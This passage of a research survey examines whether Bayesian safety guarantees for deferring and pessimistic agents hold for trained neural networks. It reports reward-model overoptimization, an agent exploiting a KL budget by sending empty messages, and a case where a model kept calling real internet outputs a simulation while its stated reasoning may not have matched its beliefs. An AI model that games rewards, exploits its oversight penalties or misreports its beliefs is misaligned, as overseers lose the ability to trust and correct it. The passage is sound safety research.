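No network can come close to every possible truth, because for any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that defeats it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation to universal prediction keeps any of universal prediction's optimality properties. But the sequences that defeat a predictor are contrived. For most ordinary tasks, it is reasonable to believe that some setting of a large network's weights comes close to the truth.

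### Random networks favor simple functions

Before training, developers set a network's weights at random. The probability that the resulting network computes a particular function acts as that function's prior probability.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior on a small problem. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3×10³⁸) possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network and measured the complexity K of each resulting function by how well its list of 128 answers compresses.

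A function's prior weight fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so these effects nearly cancel, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ would almost certainly be very complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2×10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

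To check whether the simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by spreading the initial weights more widely. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was too little to offset the huge number of complex ones. These networks did much worse on simple targets even though the architecture stayed the same, which is good evidence that the prior matters. Networks with widely spread initial weights also did worse on two standard image datasets, although those were too large for the full Bayesian calculation.

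The experiment also shows that a network can represent a function and still give it negligible weight. The ten-layer network could represent all 2¹²⁸ functions, but in one test with 10,000 samples, the version with the stronger bias never learned a function with complexity above about 70. Both versions did poorly on very complex targets.

### How small the prior weight can be

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a related result for larger networks. They imagine drawing random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. They assume that a narrower network, the teacher, produced the correct labels, so their main theorem assumes realizability.

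Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. If the number of training examples is larger than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen network's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is below ε.

The probability p is higher than one might expect, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, the teacher has only 3 hidden units, and every weight takes one of four values. The large network matches the teacher if 3 of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 97 have outgoing weights of 0. The incoming weights of those 97 units can be anything, so only 130 of the 1,100 weights have to take particular values, and p is at least 4⁻¹³⁰ instead of 4⁻¹¹⁰⁰. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 3,800 examples are enough, compared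 with about 31,000 if all the weights had to match.

Buzaglo and colleagues also estimate how small a teacher would have to be to explain the performance of real image classifiers. For ResNet18, a standard network with an error rate of about 30% on the ImageNet dataset, the teacher could have about 241,000 parameters. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because the usual training methods might not find such a small network.

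This is encouraging for prediction. But at two bits per parameter, the teacher takes 482,000 bits to describe, which guarantees a prior weight of only about 10^(−145,000). For Cohen and Hutter's safety bound to be useful at that weight, 1−β would have to be even smaller. The actual prior weight may be larger than this minimum, but a model of a whole environment would presumably take more bits to describe than an image classifier.

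Compression gives similar evidence for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first bounds on these models' errors that were tight enough to be informative. The bounds use a prior that favors models with a short compressed description, and Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to produce models that compress extremely well. For example, if a model trained on 10 million independent documents compresses to a million bits, a standard bound of this type limits its error rate on new documents to about 19 percentage points above its training error rate. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the method from documents to individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts.

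### Whether training samples fairly from the posterior

Developers train useful networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, rather than by drawing random weights until they fit the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues note that earlier experiments with random drawing could handle only a few dozen examples.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on their small problem from 1,000 random starting points and compared the complexity of the learned functions with a Bayesian prediction based on the measured prior. The prediction worked well across several targets and training-set sizes. They also cite an earlier comparison on many datasets and architectures, which found that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agree to a first approximation.

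A first approximation is enough to explain typical behavior, but the safety proofs depend on improbable hypotheses. A function with a posterior probability of 0.01% will probably never appear in 1,000 training runs, but the pessimistic agent in an earlier example had to consider hypotheses with posterior weights of a few trillionths.

The simplicity bias makes this worse. Suppose one function predicts that a machine always works, while another adds an exception that takes 20 more bits to describe. If the exception has not come up yet, both functions fit the data equally well, and a prior proportional to 2^(−K) favors the simpler one by about a million to one. Even if training samples perfectly from the posterior, a group of ten networks has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one that learned the exception. Cohen and Hutter's proof needs a hypothesis of this kind, the copy μ_E.

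It is also unclear how far results on small networks apply to large ones. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial bias toward simplicity.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a single network to make the predictions that a Bayesian mixture would make. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) did this with data from randomly generated programs. A network that minimizes its log loss over many such programs should learn to predict the next symbol by weighing the programs that could have produced the sequence so far. With unlimited programs and computing time, this would be universal prediction.

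They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Random programs generated the sequences, each running for at most 1,000 steps. All the networks predicted better than a loose benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence, and larger networks generally did better. This training also helped transformers slightly on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

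Exact universal prediction is impossible to compute, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained and tested the networks on simpler data with a known Bayes-optimal predictor. The largest transformer matched that predictor almost exactly, and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, came close. This is strong evidence that training can produce a network that predicts much like a Bayesian mixture on data like its training data.

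But when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs still did fairly well. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the transformers may have failed because they identified each symbol's position with a code and had not been trained on the codes for positions after 256. A different code might solve this problem. However, the transformers' excellent results on shorter sequences did not indicate that they would fail on longer ones.

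Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their method converges to universal prediction if the network can represent the target and training can find it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence that modern networks approximate universal prediction as preliminary. They consider it an open question whether the bias toward narrow networks extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training methods. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine learning techniques might be able to implement their Golden Handcuffs agent if neural networks succeed because they approximate universal prediction.

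### Cold posteriors

Even if a network can represent the right function, the Bayesian model that uses it can be wrong. If the prior and the likelihood were both right, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, with η = 1, would give the best predictions on average. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that the ordinary posterior over a network's weights predicted worse than standard training, and that a cold posterior, with η above 1, predicted better. In the regression example, by contrast, a lower η helped.

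Researchers have proposed several explanations, including data curation. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if three people independently gave it the same label. That label is then roughly as informative as three separate ones, but the usual likelihood counts it only once, so the likelihood should be cubed (η = 3).

Data augmentation is another possible cause. Developers often train on cropped or flipped copies of each image, which makes it unclear how many independent observations the data contain. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation largely explained the effect in their experiments, but later work found that the effect can persist with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

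A third possible cause is the prior. Most Bayesian neural networks give every weight the same bell-curve prior, which may not match the weights or functions of trained networks. The effect may also depend on how researchers approximate the posterior, which they cannot compute exactly for a large network. As of November 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect* still treats these as competing explanations. According to the paper, if the prior is the main cause, replacing it should change the effect across different approximation methods.

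*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it follows the training data less closely than it should. In the earlier measurement example, if the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 1/9, ordinary Bayes underfits because it learns too slowly, and the right learning rate is 9.

An agent that learns too slowly is at least cautious, since it takes longer to discard hypotheses. Raising η to improve its average predictions removes some of that caution. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and the data favor one by 1,000 to 1. With η = 3, the odds become a billion to one, which could remove the other hypothesis from the plausible set. Until researchers know which part of the model is wrong, designers cannot assume that a Bayesian neural network's posterior weights are accurate.

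### Unfamiliar inputs

Ebtekar and colleagues use a small example to show why a good fit to the training data does not settle what happens elsewhere. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. The data show that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for an input of 0. But

f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

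with the result reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits the data equally well and gives 9. Altogether, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and they are equally divided among the 19 possible answers for 0.

A learner needs a prior preference for some functions to favor one answer over another. Experience with other problems does not remove this need, because the same counting argument applies to which problem comes next. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs that can use all available information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the data, but acknowledge that this does not ensure accurate predictions.

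A preference for simplicity can be harmful when the inputs change. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that are reliable only in the training data. For example, a network might recognize boats by the water around them. It would do well on new photographs from the same collection but fail on a boat in a parking lot.

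*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al., 2021) shows that Bayesian averaging over many plausible networks, even when accurately approximated, can do worse than a single conventionally trained network when the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Their explanation involves features that never vary in training, such as a corner pixel that is always black (value 0). The weight on that pixel has no effect on the training loss, so its posterior stays the same as its prior however much data there is. If noise later makes the pixel bright, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random weight, and the average prediction gets worse. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weight toward 0, so the pixel has almost no effect on the prediction.

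This is bad for accuracy but could be useful for deference, because the sampled networks disagree about the bright pixel, and an agent that responds to disagreement would ask for help. The conventional network ignores the pixel, which is correct if the pixel is noise, but it would also ignore a new warning light.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would also be uncertain in new situations. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* proves this for a universal predictor that imitates trusted humans. The proof resembles Cohen and Hutter's, but it uses altered copies of the models of the humans. Each copy behaves like the original model until a simple new event happens, then pursues some simple goal. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives noticeable probability to actions that the humans would never take.

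More training data hardly reduces the problem, because simple new events keep occurring. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even a perfect approximation to universal prediction would therefore sometimes be wrong about what a mentor would do in a new situation. A deferring agent needs its network to preserve uncertainty about the mentor's actions in such situations, and a single network that has converged on the simplest explanation may not.

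### Theorems that tolerate a small error

Some theorems about neural networks hold under approximate realizability. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their result to a teacher that makes some mistakes by accepting any random network whose training error is below a threshold, instead of requiring a perfect fit. The number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example with 100 hidden units and ε = 0.05, this is about 20 times as many examples, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not limit the teacher's error, but that error adds to the bound on the chosen network's error. If the teacher is wrong 1% of the time, the bound is about 1% plus ε. The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues do not require any model to be true either.

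These theorems limit the average error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Where the deferral and pessimism theorems compared earlier require a true hypothesis, it must be exactly true. A low average error is a poor substitute because it still allows occasional errors. In the workshop example, a model that is right about the first 49 uses of the machine and wrong about the 50th is 98% accurate.

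## Whether the guarantees carry over to trained neural agents

The theoretical agents calculate exact posterior weights. This was feasible in the tests of the querying imitator and the exploding bandit because the classes were small. A large neural network keeps no posterior weights, so the proofs would not apply to it even if some setting of its parameters matched the truth exactly. Developers have to use substitutes, which in experiments reduce many ordinary errors but often miss the errors a deferring agent most needs to notice.

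### What a trained agent replaces

The usual substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, a small group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points.

| Part of the theoretical agent | Substitute in a trained agent | Premise that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior over the class | An ensemble, or one network that approximates the posterior | The inverse weight of the truth is a martingale |
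| Plausible set | The few networks in the ensemble | The set contains the truth and, for the pessimistic agent, the copy μ_E |
| Worst-case search over plausible environments and all policies | Learned estimates of value, and a policy that gradient descent finds | The pessimistic value is never above the true value |
| Exact rule for deferral | A threshold on an uncertainty score | The agent defers whenever the proof needs it to |

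The first two rows of the table matter most. The martingale argument requires posterior weights, which gradient descent does not produce. A handful of networks is also unlikely to include anything like μ_E, because of the simplicity bias described in the previous section.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* calls it an open question how to approximate the querying imitator with a practical amount of computation. It suggests that an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophes are possible, it does not endorse using an ensemble without a strong argument that the members cover all the relevant kinds of plausible model.

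Golden Handcuffs would also be hard to train, although it has no plausible set. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest a variant that defers when a "hell" outcome, which sets all future rewards to −L, seems likely to arise soon. In the ideal agent, the probability of this outcome comes entirely from the prior. A network trained on ordinary experience would never encounter the outcome, so it could learn to predict that it does not happen, even in new situations.

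### Networks that agree when they are wrong

The case for ensembles is that their networks should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from a fixed dataset, calls disagreement a reliable proxy for uncertainty in regions the training data do not cover. Designers can make an agent pessimistic by subtracting a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward. For example, if an action has a predicted reward of 0.9, the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the penalty coefficient is 2, the agent values the action at 0.5.

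*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested whether disagreement rises when the world itself changes. In the simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a floor. Three networks learned to predict the effects of the robot's actions from camera images, using recordings made with the same friction throughout.

In familiar conditions, disagreement among the networks predicted their error one step ahead moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. A planning agent has to predict further ahead by feeding the networks their own predictions, and by 15 steps the correlation had dropped to 0.22.

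Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs where the floor became slippery. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times the usual level, came from a change in lighting that had no effect on the block.

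The networks received the last three camera frames, which were enough to detect that the block was sliding. To check whether the networks used this information, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all the motion. The error changed by only a few percent, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block had moved only while the robot was touching it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame, and learning about sliding would have improved the training predictions very little.

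None of the three networks used the block's motion, so it could not make them disagree. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help unless its members used the motion. Their explanation is convincing for this system, because the fully trained public version of the model did not use the motion either. But they tested only one task and one type of model, and they trained their three networks for only about 5% as many steps as the public version.

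Comparing each prediction with what the camera recorded next worked much better. On the slippery floor, the mismatch rose to 2.08 times its usual level. Like the tests discussed earlier, this simple test of fit can only detect an error after the robot has acted.

Hiding some of the input during training can help in other cases. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) studies simulated control tasks in which sensors fail or give shifted readings. The ensembles adapt without an expert by learning from their own combined choice of action. They recovered when random masking hid parts of the observations, but not when every network received the full observations.

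### Agents that ask for help

A warning signal is useful only if it leads the agent to ask for help in time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right without looking for the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor. The first agent asked it for an action whenever an uncertainty score crossed a threshold.

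Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels. Five of the scores measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. With any of them, the agent got the coin more often than without help. But it asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking.

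To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies for when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. One policy received the screen as input, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). This suggests that the agent's features, like those of the robot's networks, did not represent something that made no difference in training, so no score based on them could detect the coin.

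In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agent had no contact with the mentor until the test, which also used unfamiliar tasks. No method was the best in more than three environments, and asking the mentor at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19 environments, performance improved substantially when they used reinforcement learning, with access to the mentor and the test environment, to find a policy for asking. They conclude that the usual rules, which compare one score with one threshold, are too simple.

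Both studies used uncertainty scores from single networks, so ensemble disagreement might work better. The mentors were programs, and human mentors may be less consistent.

Random asking does well in these games partly because early help can prevent later mistakes and a failure loses the agent only one level's reward. It would not protect the workshop. After 49 uses of the machine, an agent that asks on a random 10% of steps and otherwise uses the machine has a 99% chance of starting the fire within the next two steps.

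### Taking the lowest of several reward models

Pessimism has had more success in training language models. Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a response. If this optimization goes too far, the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls.

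In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and gave each response the lowest of the five scores. A much larger reward model took the place of human judges, labeling the training data and measuring the quality of the final responses. In some runs, Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong because human judges often disagree.

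In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and chose the one with the highest score. Scoring each response by the lowest of its five scores eliminated the fall in quality. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the fall in quality, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

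Coste and colleagues explain that using the lowest score from five reward models works as long as at least one of them does not overrate the response. This condition is weaker than realizability because no single model has to be right about everything, and a different model can be accurate where others err. The method fails if all five overrate the same response.

Suppose each of five models independently overrates 10% of bad responses. All five then overrate only one bad response in 100,000, so 12,500 bad responses will probably include none of these. If the models also share an error that affects 1% of bad responses, all five will overrate about 125 of the 12,500, and a search for the highest score is likely to pick one of them.

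Real reward models share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model chose the best of many responses, others from the same pretrained model also tended to overrate its choice. Larger models had the same problem. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretrained models than when they shared one. Coste and colleagues' five models all came from the same pretrained model.

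Members of even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Language models that optimized for factual summaries made them too short, and those that optimized for summary quality made them too long. Chat assistants overused standard answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score, the most pessimistic rule, generally worked less well than alternatives such as the median.

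*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, training on a large enough ensemble works as well as training on the true reward. If the models share errors, training on the ensemble still falls short. The gap between training on the true reward and on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the error and as the KL penalty gets weaker, so even a small shared error can cause a large gap when the penalty is weak.

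### Training pessimism into a single network

Another option is to train one reward model to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an ordinary reward model against a policy that exploits its errors. For each prompt, the policy generates up to 128 responses and picks the one the reward model rates highest. Fine-tuning lowers the ratings of these picks relative to those of a reference policy's responses, while a second term in the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data. In effect, the method searches for a reward function that fits the data but rates the policy as low as possible, much as the pessimistic agent assumes the worst plausible environment.

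Xu and colleagues used this method to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, and a larger language model compared the summaries with human ones. Without a KL penalty, the model trained with the pessimistic reward model won 40.8% of comparisons, while the one trained with the ordinary reward model won only 7.2%. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so on this task pessimism mostly had the same effect as the penalty.

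Their theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class of reward models, which Xu and colleagues describe as standard in this field. It compares the learned policy only with policies that the data cover well. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, there are 100,000 human comparisons, and the coverage coefficient is 1. If the logarithm of the effective number of reward models is about a billion, or one for each parameter of a billion-parameter model, the bound on the shortfall is about 1,700, although the expected rewards of two policies can never differ by more than 2.

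*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that training reward models against adversarial inputs makes them harder to exploit. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training was less accurate on held-out data than the ordinary one, but it produced better language models. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform when a policy is optimized to exploit its errors.

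None of these language models can defer. If every available response is bad, they still give one, whereas the pessimistic agent would defer to its mentor.

### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty is meant to keep an agent close to a base policy, usually a network that imitates human text. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that this can fail even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor whose model class includes the humans' true policy.

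Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose humans never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the imitator from the humans is only about 0.01 nats, which is an excellent score. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the humans. Realizability limits how badly the imitator predicts the humans, but it does not stop an agent from seeking out the mistakes that remain.

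The main theorem concerns a simple event E that has never happened before. Let U be the agent's utility function, which may differ from what its designers want. Once E happens, there is a policy that is nearly optimal for U, and whose KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, s sets how good a plan the policy looks for, and d is a constant.

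The proof uses the altered copies of the human models from the previous section, which now pursue U after E. Each copy's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's, and both fit the past equally well, so together the copies have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that a policy pursuing U gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is then at most Δ, which bounds the KL divergence.

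This bound does not grow with time. If Δ is 100 bits and the agent takes another million actions, the KL divergence averages at most 0.0001 bits per action. Most of it comes from the switch to the new behavior, because the imitator then predicts more of the same from the agent's recent actions in the history. A patient agent can also imitate humans until a suitable event occurs and use its whole KL allowance then.

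The paper tests part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the sentiment of the student's replies was more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the nats this strategy used were in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it on the same strategy but only partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

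When the conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore provides little reassurance.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always produce behavior that the base model would produce in about one of 22,000 conversations. The paper argues that real teachers would be silent like this even less often, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from that of real teachers than from that of the base model that imitates them.

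The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behavior with little penalty. It does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian predictor. Also, the theory says the behavior is simple because it is optimal for the reward, whereas silence in the experiment was simple for some other reason.

The proposed remedy is to use the querying imitator as the base policy. As long as the humans' true policy stays plausible, this imitator is never more likely than the humans to take any given action, so limiting how far an agent diverges from the imitator also limits how far it diverges from the humans. The agent would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. This remedy requires realizability, an exact posterior, and a small enough α, and nobody has built a practical version.

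### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

A trained model can also fail to accept a true explanation it can recognize. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

Anthropic looked most closely at a model called Claude Mythos 5 and showed each output the model had received to separate copies of it, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the test, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the outputs as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address the question. It treated signs of the real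 internet as evidence of a very elaborate simulation.

Some of this difference could be reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions. If a simulation could reproduce everything on the internet, the outputs would be very weak evidence against a simulation, and under Bayes' rule the model's initial confidence would barely change. But Anthropic concludes that the evidence was strong and the model's reasoning biased. When Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the model became much less likely to say yes as the test went on, then somewhat more likely near the end.

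The model could evidently consider the true explanation, so a missing hypothesis does not account for the mistake. But what the model wrote may not match what it believed, and Anthropic regrets relying on the models' statements in its first report. The incidents also do not test the safety theorems, because the models had no explicit hypothesis class, exact posterior, or rule for deferring to a mentor.
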